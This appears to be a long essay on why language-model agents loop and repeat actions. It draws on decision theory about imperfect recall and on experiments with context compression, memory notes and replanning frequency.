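The student that kept running into the same contradiction is an example of this middle kind. It kept repeating the same faulty argument in slightly different sentences. The persistent bias that Pipis and colleagues found in their puzzles would explain this, since each time the model starts over, it still rates the same wrong step slightly above the others. Its preferences haven't changed, and it may not have copied any text. This explains why an agent keeps returning to one failed approach, but not why an agent abandons an approach that was working.

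Copying explains some of the recorded cases better than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it would drop `sudo`, then issued the same command with `sudo` still in it. Copying is the most natural explanation there, because the stated plan was right and the old command was in the context. It fits the Django run less well. If Qwen3-32B had copied its earlier `CharField` fix, the second version should have included the neighbouring line, which it left out. The model probably worked out the fix again from the bug report.

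## The view that repeating is reasonable for an agent that forgets

An agent that works out the same fix twice makes no mistake the second time if its context contains no record of the first. Someone who can't remember locking the front door is sensible to go back and check, even for the third time in one evening, if they have forgotten the first two checks. On this view, a looping agent has orderly preferences and reasons well, but it lacks information it once had.

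### What counts as forgetting

Economists call this kind of forgetting imperfect recall. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes it with information sets, which group situations that the decision maker can't tell apart. Any strategy has to treat the situations in a set alike. A decision maker has perfect recall if all the situations in each set share the same history of earlier information sets and its own actions. Otherwise, it has forgotten something and its recall is imperfect.

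If a language-model agent's context contains exactly the same text at two moments, the model can't respond to any difference between them.

*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott et al., 2023) distinguishes two ways to forget. A forgetful agent doesn't remember what it saw or chose. It may know that it picked an approach to the date bug, but not which one. An absent-minded agent can't tell whether it has made the choice at all, and this is the kind of forgetting that leads to repeats.

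Plain forgetfulness causes a different kind of failure. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a football player who picks a side before the whistle, forgets the choice, and picks again just before the penalty kick. The shot works only if the two picks match. A coding agent could fail the same way if it edited one file to suit the date library, lost part of its history, and then edited the next file to suit the regular expression.

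An agent with a complete transcript can't be absent-minded in the formal sense, because every step makes its context longer and so no two moments look the same. But Piccione and Rubinstein also allow for a driver who can picture every junction perfectly and still can't work out that he is at the seventeenth. A model with 200 steps in its context might similarly fail to notice that an edit is already in place. This could be what happened with Qwen3-32B and its two `CharField` fixes. But the explanation then excludes very little, because almost any loop counts as forgetting if failing to use a record is the same as not having one.

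### The absent-minded driver

Forgetting can also make an agent abandon a good plan. In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, a man in a bar plans his drive home. Leaving the highway at the first junction takes him to a dangerous area, worth 0 to him. Leaving at the second takes him home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The junctions look identical, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

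If he can't randomise, his best plan is to continue every time, for a payoff of 1. Suppose instead that he continues with probability p at each junction. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so his average payoff is

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now he reaches a junction and thinks again. Under his plan, he gets to the second junction two-thirds as often as the first, so he gives the first a probability of 1/(1 + 2/3), or 0.6. He then looks for the best p from here on, treating it as one choice that governs both junctions. From the first junction, p is worth 4p − 3p². From the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. He therefore maximises

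0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p)

The answer is p = 1/3, and by this calculation, changing the plan raises his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at every junction gets V(1/3) = 1 on average, a quarter less than under the original plan.

His mistake is to treat the 0.4 chance that he has got past the first junction as fixed. That figure comes from the old plan. The new rule would have applied at the first junction too, so he would have got past it less often.

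He could correct the 0.6 to fit the new rule, recalculate p, and repeat until the two agree. He would then continue with probability 4/9, which still does worse than the plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein stress that the driver wants to change his plan "despite no new information and no change in his preferences". He always knew that he would reach a junction, and he values the three destinations as he did in the bar. So an agent can drop a plan and do worse as a result without having circular or shifting preferences. With perfect recall this can't happen, because a plan that is best at the start remains best at every later step.

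### Whether he chooses for both junctions

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. In a passage that Piccione and Rubinstein quote in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they object that the driver "can determine the action only there, and not at the other intersection". He should therefore assume that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other junction, and compare his two options at this one:

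leave now: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

continue now: 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

The two are equal, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Aumann, Hart and Perry restate the general point in *The Forgetful Passenger* that the best decision at the planning stage is also the best at the moment of action.

Piccione and Rubinstein don't accept that this is the only way to read the problem. They ask what "mysterious psychic process" would convince the driver that a change of mind here is a one-off, when he may soon face identical circumstances. Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, similarly object that an argument that persuades the driver at this junction should also persuade him at the other.

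The complaint has some merit for language models. The same model reading the same context gives each action the same probability, so a line of reasoning that leads it off the plan once is likely to do so again. But that is a reason to keep to the plan, since the driver loses money by deviating at both junctions. In a post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai suggests that the driver recompute the original plan at each junction and follow it. An agent could do this as long as the task description stays in its context, and it wouldn't have to estimate how far it had got.

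Milano and Perea themselves argue instead that seeing a junction gives the driver new information, because it rules out the possibility that he has already left the highway. Their driver plans to continue with probability 2/3 but, once on the road, continues with probability 0.53. The payoffs below are averages over many trips, as the driver would calculate them in the bar.

| Chance of continuing | How the driver arrives at it | Average payoff |
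|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | Best plan from the bar | 1.33 |
| 0.53 | Milano and Perea's choice on the road | 1.28 |
| 4/9 | Recalculates until belief and rule agree | 1.19 |
| 1/3 | Recalculates once for both junctions | 1.00 |

Forgetting can even lead to something like a money pump. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, chance decides with equal odds whether the road has one junction or two. The driver always continues, and he can't tell any of the junctions apart. At each one, someone offers him a bet that pays $1.10 if he is on the one-junction road and costs $1 if he isn't. If he thinks the odds are even, he accepts. But on the two-junction road he accepts twice without knowing it and loses $2, so he loses an average of 45 cents a trip. A driver who allowed for the extra junction would put the chance of being on the one-junction road at one in three and refuse. Both drivers have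 consistent preferences, and the first loses money only because he miscounts how often he makes the same decision.

### When doing it again is the best policy

Forgetting makes the driver depart from a plan, but it can also make repetition the best plan available. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate this.

Suppose an agent has to back up a database before changing it. A backup takes 2 minutes. Without one, someone will later spend 100 minutes rebuilding the data. The backup goes to a server that the agent can't read, and after each backup the scaffold clears the agent's history, so its context looks the same as before. Each time, the agent either runs the backup or moves on to the next task. Extra backups do no harm apart from the time they take.

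A fixed rule does badly here. An agent that always moves on loses 100 minutes, and an agent that always runs the backup never finishes. So let it run the backup with probability r each time. The average number of backups is r/(1 − r), and the chance that it moves on without making any is 1 − r. The expected cost is

2r/(1 − r) + 100(1 − r)

The agent loses the least time, about 26 minutes, when r is about 0.86. At that value it makes about six backups on average, and ten or more in roughly one run in five. An observer with the full log would see a loop, but no other rule available to this agent does better.

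Repeating the backup can be reasonable even if the agent thinks one probably exists. Under this rule, about 86% of the agent's decisions come after the first backup. If it moves on, it has a 14% chance of losing 100 minutes, for an expected loss of about 14 minutes. If it runs the backup again, it spends 2 minutes now and, on average, another 12 on later backups. The expected losses are equal, as they were for the driver who kept to his plan.

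If the agent reasoned like the driver who chose for both junctions, it would conclude that the backup probably exists and lower r to about 0.62, which would raise its average time to 41 minutes.

The agent should repeat an action more often when more is at stake. If making a backup takes c minutes and not having one loses L minutes, the best average number of backups is √(L/c) − 1. When a backup takes 2 minutes, that average is about 6 for a loss of 100 minutes and about 70 for a loss of 10,000.

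If the agent remembers a single bit, "done" or "not done", it makes one backup, which takes 2 minutes, and moves on. Forgetting differs from circular preferences in that this small change fixes it without altering the agent's goals.

The example also shows that forgetting justifies only a limited amount of repetition. With the original numbers, the best rule makes 50 or more backups in only about one run in 2,000. An agent that runs a harmless two-minute step hundreds of times is therefore unlikely to be following the best policy for an agent that forgets, even if it has forgotten everything. If the agent can see that the step has failed, the argument doesn't apply. Experiments that remove an agent's record could test whether real agents repeat steps because they have lost track of them.

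### Fixed rules and situations that look alike

The backup agent needs randomness because an agent following a fixed rule can't escape a situation that keeps recurring. Suppose a phone agent sees only the current screen and is looking for a setting under one of five menu entries. Its rule is to tap the first entry and go back if the setting isn't there. If the setting is under another entry, the agent will keep returning to the menu and tapping the first entry forever. If it picks an entry at random each time, it needs five attempts on average. If it also keeps a list of the entries it has tried and skips them, it needs three on average.

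*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) shows how large the loss can be. Its example amounts to two identical-looking rooms, each with two doors. One door leads to the other room and gives a reward of R, while the second leads back into the same room and gives a reward of −R. The door with the positive reward is on the left in one room and on the right in the other.

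An agent that always goes left earns R at most once, then loses R at every step. An agent that chooses by coin toss earns zero on average. An agent that alternates between left and right loses R at most once, then earns R at every step, but it has to remember which way it went last. Randomising therefore avoids the worst result, but one bit of memory does better. The gap between these rules can be arbitrarily large because R can be any size.

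Gumaan's small model followed a fixed rule of this kind when it repeated failed calls that the scaffold had deleted. In Pipis and colleagues' reasoning models, randomness partly made up for errors in what the models had learned, but an absent-minded agent can need randomness even if it has learned everything correctly.

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that a single agent that forgets nothing always has a fixed strategy at least as good as any random one. Piccione and Rubinstein prove the stronger result that tossing a coin at each step can beat every fixed strategy only if the agent is absent-minded, meaning it can't tell whether it has already faced the same decision, and not if it only forgets which approach it chose.

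An agent that randomises its actions across hundreds of similar situations is close to wandering aimlessly, and a random action can also delete a good edit. The computer scientist Michael Littman showed in 1994 that finding the best fixed rule without memory is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the case.

### Why build an agent that forgets

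A designer may have reasons to let an agent forget, even though computers have plenty of memory. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and several co-authors have collected such reasons in a series of papers. One is privacy. They describe a driving assistant that takes over when the driver makes a serious error. It has to judge how good the driver is but may not store information about them. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a medical system that screens blood donors and deletes what it learned about the people it turned down.

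Other agents forget because of how they run. Copies of one agent may work in different places without knowing what the others have done. A developer may test an agent in a simulation and not want it to remember after deployment how it acted there.

Poker programs are the closest match to a coding agent. They can't store every detail of a hand's history, so their designers let them forget the less important parts and use the saved computation to represent the current situation in more detail. Tewolde and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that the first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em relied on this. Context compression does the same, dropping old steps to leave room for the current file. This works well if the dropped steps don't matter, but in the backup example the scaffold dropped the only part that did.

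Planning well for an agent that forgets is hard. A computer can find the best strategy for an agent with perfect recall in a time that grows moderately with the size of the problem, but with imperfect recall, even deciding whether any strategy reaches a given payoff is NP-hard. The 2023 paper shows that this holds even for problems at most three moves deep in which every decision looks the same to the agent. In the 2026 paper, Tewolde and colleagues built 61 test problems and found that the commercial solver Gurobi failed on all but tiny ones.

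They therefore look for something easier, a strategy that the agent couldn't improve by changing only its present action, which is the test Aumann, Hart and Perry apply to the driver. Their best algorithms find such strategies quickly, often many times faster than standard methods. The best strategy always passes the test, but worse ones can too.

dadadarren (2021), in *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities*, discusses an example of this from Aumann, Hart and Perry. A road has three junctions that look alike. Leaving at them pays 7, 0 and 22 in turn, and passing all three pays 2. The best plan is to leave at once, for 7. But continuing with probability 1/2 also passes the test, although it averages only 6.5. To a driver on the road it even looks better than leaving, with an expected payoff of about 7.1. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply that an absent-minded driver can coordinate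 with himself only at the planning stage, so he should keep to the plan he made there.

An agent that forgets may have consistent preferences and still repeat itself more than the best plan without memory would, because nobody could compute that plan exactly. Designers can usually restore the missing record more easily than they can compute a better plan that works without it.

### Whether the agent should have kept a record

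One could object that the agent shouldn't have forgotten. Battigalli (1997) notes that game theorists have generally treated perfect recall as part of rationality. The objection doesn't apply to Piccione and Rubinstein's driver only because they assume he can't use any external device to keep track, whereas a coding agent usually can. If the backup agent can write "done" to a file in a few seconds, it could cut the average time it spends from 26 minutes to just over 2. Repeating the backup is then sequential incoherence in the broad sense.

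The reply is that this depends on what the agent knew and could do before it forgot. Some scaffolds shorten the history without warning the model, so the model has no particular reason to write a note. Even if it writes one, it will look for the note later only if its instructions mention notes or it checks for them by habit. Notes also take up context when the model reads them back, so an agent that records every step may use up the space saved by shortening the history.

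The objection succeeds if the agent knew that its history would disappear and had an easy, reliable way to leave itself a note. In that case, its mistake was leaving no note after the first backup, though the fifth backup may still have been the right choice given what it could see by then. If it had no warning, or nowhere to write, it had no better option, and the people who designed the scaffold are at fault. Neither case gives any reason to think that its preferences are circular.

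## What agents do when their history is shortened or removed

If forgetting causes loops, an agent should repeat itself more often when its scaffold removes part of its history, and less often when the scaffold restores it. Scaffolds routinely remove old history to save space, so researchers can test both predictions on ordinary agents.

The tests have to separate three failures that look the same in a log. The record of an earlier action may be missing from the context, it may be present but have no effect on what the agent does next, or it may be wrong. Repeating a finished step can be reasonable if the record is missing or lists the step as unfinished, but not if the record correctly shows that the step is done.

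### How scaffolds shorten a history

Context compression replaces older parts of an agent's history with a summary, or deletes them, so that the history fits in the model's context window. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes any compression method by how it shortens the text, when it does so, and how much it removes.

Truncation deletes the oldest messages. Tool-result clearing replaces old outputs with a placeholder, so the agent can see that it ran the tests but not what they reported. Summarisation has a model, often the agent's own, write a shorter account of the old messages. Some products combine these methods:

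| Agent | When it compresses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | After 80 events, or at a token limit | Replaces the older half of the log with a summary |
| Gemini CLI | At half of the context window | Cuts tool outputs short and summarises the older 70% |
| Claude Code | Near the end of the context window | Clears tool outputs and summarises the whole history |

The context window is the most text a model can read at once. Satish and colleagues cite a trace of 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions in which the median compression removed 72.8% of the text in the context window. An agent's history can be compressed several times during a long task, and each summary after the first is based partly on the previous summary instead of on the original events.

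Satish and colleagues ran coding agents nearly 35,000 times with different settings for compressing their history. They measured how often the agents succeeded but did not count repeated actions. For a mid-sized Qwen model on 100 SWE-bench bugs, success with the main methods ranged from about the same as with the full history to 11 points lower. On Terminal-Bench, 11 of 12 methods lowered success by 5 to 13 points. The researchers suspect that a coding agent can recover its progress from the edited files, while terminal tasks depend more on outputs that the agent saw earlier.

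### More compression, more repeats

Chen and colleagues measured looping directly in CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through many small tool calls. Whenever the history passed a set length, their scaffold kept the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and had the model summarise everything in between. They counted a run as looping if it contained at least one exact repeat.

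Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history. The rate rose to 51.0% when the scaffold compressed the history at 8,192 tokens, 57.3% at 4,096 and 64.7% at 2,048.

Compression also made the runs longer, which gives an agent more chances to repeat itself. But the share of actions that were exact repeats rose too, from 6.6% to 24.8% at the 4,096-token limit, while the share that were only similar to earlier calls fell from 46.7% to 34.3%. Forgetting would explain this pattern quite well, because an agent that has lost the record of a step should tend to take exactly the same step again.

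Two larger Qwen3 models also looped more when their history was compressed. Llama-3.1-8B looped about as often with its full history (44.0% of runs) as with summaries (43.7%), so lost history can't be the cause of its looping.

On the same tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's loop rate was 33.1% with full history and 61.9% with compression, which is 1.9 times as high. The ratio was 1.4 for Gemini 3.1 Flash and 1.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The headline ratio of 2.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro compares all the full-history runs with only those summarised runs that were long enough to trigger compression, and long runs loop more anyway.

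Even the same-task figures may be a little high, because a task was included only if its summarised run was long, and looping lengthens runs. Over all 300 tasks the ratios were 1.6, 1.3 and 1.1, but these include short runs in which the scaffold never compressed anything.

The context limits in these experiments were also tiny. The Gemini agents compressed their history at 1,400 tokens, while commercial agents may do so only after hundreds of thousands. The results show that compression can cause repeats, but not how often this happens in products.

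Chen and colleagues compared runs with and without loops in six Qwen3 and Gemini models. In all six, runs with a loop failed more often, on average 59.5% of the time against 33.4% for runs without one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 48% and 12%. Hard tasks could cause both the loops and the failures. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to stop nearly all of its looping, its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%, so looping in that model seems to be mostly a symptom of being stuck. Two larger Qwen3 models gained about 7 points from the same training.

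### Deleting the record of one call

The most direct test of forgetting removes a single record and changes nothing else. Chen and colleagues took 300 histories from 253 tasks, each ending after compression, just before Qwen3-8B had to choose an action. They chose the histories before sampling any new actions, and included runs that looped and runs that didn't.

Each history had two versions, one that included the latest completed call and its result and one that left them out. The model wrote its next action eight times from each version. The repeat rate was 3.3% with the call and result present and 48.8% without them.

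The high rate without the record is expected of an absent-minded agent that chooses consistently, because deleting the record puts the agent roughly back where it was before it made the call.

A second test looked at 150 points where the compressed agent had actually looped. The researchers rebuilt the context in six ways and measured how often the model made the call in question:

| What the context contains | Makes the call |
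|---|---|
| History from before the agent first made the call | 73.7% |
| The same, plus a note that it proposed the call but did not run it | 73.9% |
| The same, with the note also stating what the call would return | 29.0% |
| History ending just after the call first ran | 4.9% |
| Full history up to the loop | 16.5% |
| Full history up to the loop, without the record of the call | 53.3% |

Adding only the text of the call changed almost nothing, which counts against copying as the main cause in this model. The result of the call mattered much more, because having the answer gives the agent a reason not to repeat the call.

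The record also had less influence later in the run. The model repeated the call 4.9% of the time just after it, but 16.5% of the time by the point of the original loop, even though the record was still in the context.

### Looking things up again

An agent that loses a fact can often look it up again, which takes time but needn't ruin the task. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (Liu, 2026) tested this in a simulated planning problem with ten jobs and a limit of 24 turns. Some tools looked up information and one carried out a job, so Liu could count the two kinds of call separately.

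GPT-5.5 made 21.0 lookups per run with its full history and 63.9 when the scaffold deleted old turns to fit the context into a fifth of its usual space. The agent re-read what it had lost but didn't redo its work, as the number of attempts to carry out a job stayed about the same. The extra lookups were not visible in the share of jobs completed, which went from 80% to 85%, a difference well within chance.

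Liu then put the missing facts back. A DeepSeek model made 38.8 tool calls with its full history and 72.9 with old turns deleted. The number fell to 35.8 when the software restored the facts that the agent could have looked up, but only to 69.0 when it restored just what the agent had learned from failed attempts. The extra calls therefore came from losing the facts that could be looked up.

A summary of the same length as the trimmed history also avoided most of the extra calls. A program produced this summary by copying the observed facts, so no model could distort them. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent can look around again, deleting old turns did not sharply increase lookups.

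### Repeating a call that is still in view

Compression makes agents loop more, mostly because they lose the record of earlier calls, but this loss does not explain the loops that also occur without compression. Chen and colleagues found that 57.3% of compressed Qwen3-8B runs looped. In 25.2% of compressed runs, the agent repeated a call that it could still read word for word in its context. In another 32.1%, it repeated only calls that the scaffold had summarised.

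The 25.2% is close to the 29.0% of runs that looped with the full history. So this model sometimes loops even when no text is missing, and compression makes it loop more.

That seems hard to square with the removal test, where the model repeated a visible call only 3.3% of the time. But a run contains many decisions. If the model had a 3.3% chance of repeating itself at each of 12 steps, about the average length of a full-history run, the chance of at least one repeat would be

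1 − 0.967^12 ≈ 33%

This calculation is rough because the risk varies between steps, but it shows how an agent can use its record nearly every time and still loop in a third of its runs.

Listing the agent's past actions in the summary did little to reduce looping. Qwen3-8B looped in 57.3% of runs with the standard summary, which already came with an instruction to keep executed actions. It looped in 52.0% when the summary included a trace of every executed call, and in 62.7% when it included a ledger of actions already tried. Each of these two alternatives had only one pass over 300 tasks, so differences of a few points may be chance. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite looped most with an action trace, in 64.4% of the runs that triggered compression, compared with 34.0% with its full history.

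Yet a short note can work almost as well as the full record. At another set of 150 looping points, Qwen3-8B repeated the call 15.3% of the time with the full record, 17.6% with one line stating the call and its result, and 43.3% with neither. The researchers made sure that this line was correct and described the call the agent was about to repeat. In a real run, the relevant entry may be missing from the ledger, or the agent may overlook it among many others. Chen and colleagues don't establish which happens more often.

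### Losing track of where the task stands

A summary can list the right facts without making clear what the agent should do next. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that an agent operates through code. Most information stays in the apps, so the agent can look it up again after its scaffold removes it from its history.

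At each of 590 compressions, they restored the apps to their exact state and let the agent continue for up to five actions, sometimes with the history as it stood before compression and sometimes with the new summary. This produced 4,640 short runs. Because the apps started in the same state either way, a harder task can't explain the difference.

With the summary, the agent's first action was more likely to fail with an error, by about 11 in every 100. Repeated calls rose by only 3 in 100 at the first action and by more at the second. Min and colleagues suggest that the agent first acts on something it no longer has right, hits an error, and then goes back to recover the missing information. (They counted any identical call as a repeat, even if it returned something new.)

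Another test looked at the last decision of a run, when the agent should declare the task finished. With a 2,000-token limit, the agent stopped in 44.6% of samples after reading a summary, 66.6% with the full history and 77.2% when the scaffold had deleted the oldest turns. An agent that doesn't realise it has finished may keep making changes and undo work that was already correct.

Truncation, which deletes old turns, worked as well as summarising them or slightly better on 147 development tasks with limits of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens. Summaries did better only at 2,000 tokens, where agents solved 72.8% of tasks with summaries and 42.2% with truncation. Min and colleagues argue that truncation does well because it keeps the latest actions and results word for word and in order, whereas a summary turns them into a general account of progress. With truncation, the agent can see what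 it was in the middle of doing, and it can look up older facts again.

A further measurement supports this. It scored, from 0 to 1, how much the agent's choice of next action differed from its choice with the full history. The difference was 0.149 when recent events stayed in the context unchanged, 0.233 when they were summarised, and 0.289 when the scaffold left them out. Compared with keeping recent events unchanged, summarising them increased the difference 60% as much as leaving them out did.

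The advantage of truncation isn't general, though. In a separate test on 168 tasks with a 4,096-token limit, the two agents disagreed about which method was better:

| What the scaffold does | MiniMax-M3 solves | Kimi-K2.7-Code solves |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the full history | 85.7% | 82.7% |
| Deletes the oldest turns | 63.7% | 58.3% |
| Summarises with a standard prompt | 71.4% | 46.1% |
| Summarises with an improved prompt | 77.1% | 84.5% |

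Min and colleagues developed the improved prompt by writing several summaries at the same point, running the agent from each, and counting errors and repeated calls. A model then compared the best and worst summaries and rewrote the summarising instructions. With the new instructions, Kimi solved nearly twice as many tasks under the same limit, so most of the harm to Kimi's performance must have come from how the summaries were written. Min and colleagues can't tell whether the old summaries left facts out, distorted them, or stated them in a way the agent didn't use.

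### Notes that go out of date

Some scaffolds let an agent keep its own notes outside the running history. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps when the environment changes. Agents had to learn what 28 tools did by trying them, because every tool had a meaningless name. Between tasks, seven of the names switched to different tools. An agent that relied on its old knowledge would then make a stale call, using a name that now referred to a different tool. Some stale calls are unavoidable, because the agent discovers a change only by making one.

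In the version with memory, the scaffold put the agent's notes on each tool into every prompt, and the agent could revise them as it went:

| Model | Stale calls per task, without and with notes | Episodes completed, without and with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 3.67 → 2.05 | 25% → 40% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.93 → 0.44 | 90% → 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.75 → 2.77 | 90% → 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.38 → 2.76 | 35% → 60% |

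Each model had only 20 episodes, so a change of 5 percentage points is a single episode. With notes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made more stale calls, probably because it hadn't corrected old entries, but it still finished more episodes. Notes can therefore help an agent overall even when they also lead it to act on outdated information.

The agents also made poor use of notes that were still informative. The seven tool names had changed places in a ring, so an agent could find a tool by following the old names in its notes. For example, if the name that used to read files now tests the network, the agent can look up the network tool's old name and call that. If that name runs a third tool, the agent can look up that tool's old name, and so on. This finds the file reader in at most six extra calls, whereas trying names at random takes 14 on average.

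Even the strongest models mostly searched exhaustively instead. Toh and colleagues treat this as a failure to use a map that the agents already had. I think that is slightly harsh, because spotting the ring is a puzzle, which is harder than reading a note. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 had also identified only about 21 or 22 of the 28 tools when the names first changed, and gaps in the map can keep an agent from following the trail.

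### When memory preserves a mistake

A false note is worse than a missing one if it stops the agent from checking. Min and colleagues found an example while improving their prompt. A summary gave the wrong name for a variable, and the agent's code failed. The model revising the summarising instructions often inferred that variables don't survive from one session to the next and added that as a rule for all later summaries, even though the agent's own instructions correctly stated that they do.

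Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call the cycle behind such errors "error reproduction". An agent stores a lesson from past runs, the lesson shapes its next runs, and the agent draws new lessons from those. Suppose a coding agent wrongly concludes that it must clear a cache before the tests will pass. It then clears the cache every time, so every successful run in its memory includes that step. Even if someone deletes the rule, the agent can learn it again from those runs.

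They compared agents that stored their lessons with agents that worked out fresh advice for each task from the raw records and then threw the advice away. Discarding the advice did better in all four comparisons:

| Model and tasks | Success, lessons stored | Success, lessons discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, online shopping | 34.0% | 46.3% |
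| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Llama-4-Scout with stored lessons did no better on household tasks than a basic agent with no memory, which solved 29.3% of them. The two agents that discarded their advice still kept full records of what had happened. In seven of nine combinations of model and task, an agent that stored only raw records also beat one that stored only lessons. So the problem seems to come more from the conclusions an agent drew from its past than from remembering it.

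The evidence that errors reproduce themselves is weaker. Wang and colleagues found that earlier lessons were associated with later ones, but didn't show that the earlier lessons caused the later ones. They also studied agents that carried memory from one task to the next, and didn't count repeats within a run. The same cycle could occur within a single long run when a scaffold writes each new summary partly from the last. If a summary wrongly lists a finished edit as still to do, the agent may make the edit again, and the next summary may or may not correct the mistake.

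## The view that loops come from replanning without commitment

Many loops occur while the agent can still read its full record, so lost memory can't explain all of them. An agent with a complete memory and a fixed goal can still go back and forth if it judges from scratch at every step which approach is best. Each judgement contains some error. When two approaches are about equally good, the error determines which one looks better, and it may favour the other one a step later.

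### What it costs to keep switching

Suppose the agent with the date bug can either repair the regular expression or use a date library, and each takes ten uninterrupted steps. Before each step, the agent re-estimates which would be quicker. Noise in the estimates makes it switch with probability 0.2. Switching uses up that step, and the agent starts again from zero because work on one approach doesn't help with the other.

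Write s for the chance of a switch and E_n for the average number of steps the agent needs to complete n in a row. It must first complete n − 1 in a row and then try one more, which sends it back to the start with probability s:

E_n = E_{n−1} + 1 + s·E_n

Starting from E_0 = 0, this gives

E_n = (1/(1 − s)^n − 1)/s

The ten-step job takes about 42 steps on average when s is 0.2 and about 13 when s is 0.05. The difference is far larger for longer jobs. A twenty-step job takes about 429 steps at 0.2 and 36 at 0.05.

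This agent's goal throughout is to finish soon, and it would have finished sooner by keeping to either approach. Its behavior is sequentially incoherent in the broad sense, even though its preferences are stable and complete. At every step it ranks its options using estimates that keep changing, so it isn't shuffling between options it can't rank.

The example exaggerates the problem by keeping the chance of a switch at 0.2 before every step. An agent that has done eight of the ten steps needs two more on its current approach and ten on the other, so only a very large error should make it switch. If the chance of a switch falls evenly from 0.2 before the first step to 0.02 before the last, the job takes about 17 steps instead of 42. The agent would do as badly as in the original example only if it also failed to count the work it had already done.

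An agent with a good memory can also avoid frequent switching without commitment. If its nine earlier estimates are in its context and their errors are independent, it can average them and cut the typical error to a third, so it would switch much less often. The explanation therefore applies only to an agent that bases each decision on its newest estimate even though it has the old ones or could have kept them.

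### Why a plan should resist second thoughts

Michael Bratman argues that once you have formed an intention, you should normally not reconsider it unless something goes wrong. On his view, an intention should be more than a record of what looked best when you formed it.

Part of the argument is that people have limited time and energy for thinking. The other part is that people decide on the main thing first and fill in the details later, so later decisions depend on earlier ones. Once the agent has chosen the date library, it can add the dependency, rewrite the imports and adapt the tests. If it reopens the choice of library at every step, it can't safely start any of that work.

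This answers a worry raised by Broome's claim that you can't create a reason to do something just by deciding to do it. Bratman defends the habit of not reopening settled questions, and he judges it by how well it serves someone over many decisions, so he doesn't need the decision to make the library a better choice. The habit will sometimes keep a person on the worse course.

The argument gives an agent a reason not to reconsider, but if the agent reconsiders anyway and the other option looks better, Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice applies again. People can avoid this problem by not reconsidering, but a language model can't, because it chooses again at every step even with a plan in its context.

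### Bold and cautious agents

AI researchers tested these ideas on simulated robots long before language-model agents existed. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) described a grid on which a robot scores points by pushing tiles into holes while the grid changes around it. Experimenters can adjust how the robot decides when to think and how its world behaves. Pollack, who had worked with Bratman on a design for such agents, expected the best strategy to depend largely on the environment.

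Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld to compare degrees of commitment. A bold agent carries out its whole plan before it reconsiders, and a cautious one reconsiders at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent their time rethinking plans that were still fine. When it changed quickly, the cautious agents did better because they noticed when a hole had disappeared or a better one had appeared, while the bold agents kept walking towards holes that were no longer there.

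Time passes in Tileworld while the robot thinks, which is much of the reason caution hurts its performance there. In many tests of language-model agents, the environment pauses until the model acts, however long that takes. If constant replanning still hurts performance in those tests, lost thinking time isn't the reason.

### The best planning frequency in two simulated worlds

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, treat instability as a cost of planning in its own right:

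C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

C_noise = k · f · (1 − Q)

The first two terms are the text the model writes and the time it takes. In the third, C_noise, f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans and k is a constant. In this formula, frequent planning does more harm the worse the plans are, and none if they are perfect. An agent should make a new plan when it expects the improvement over the old one to exceed the sum of these terms. Paglieri and colleagues never calculate C_noise, so the formula is a hypothesis about why replanning might hurt.

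They tested planning frequency in two worlds that wait for the agent to act. In one, the agent has to find its way to a target through a network of which it sees only the nearby part. The other, Crafter, is a survival game in the style of Minecraft with 22 achievements. Llama-3.3-70B, without any extra training, played each world 100 times at each frequency. It did best in both when it planned at intervals. These are its results in Crafter:

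| When the model plans | Score | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

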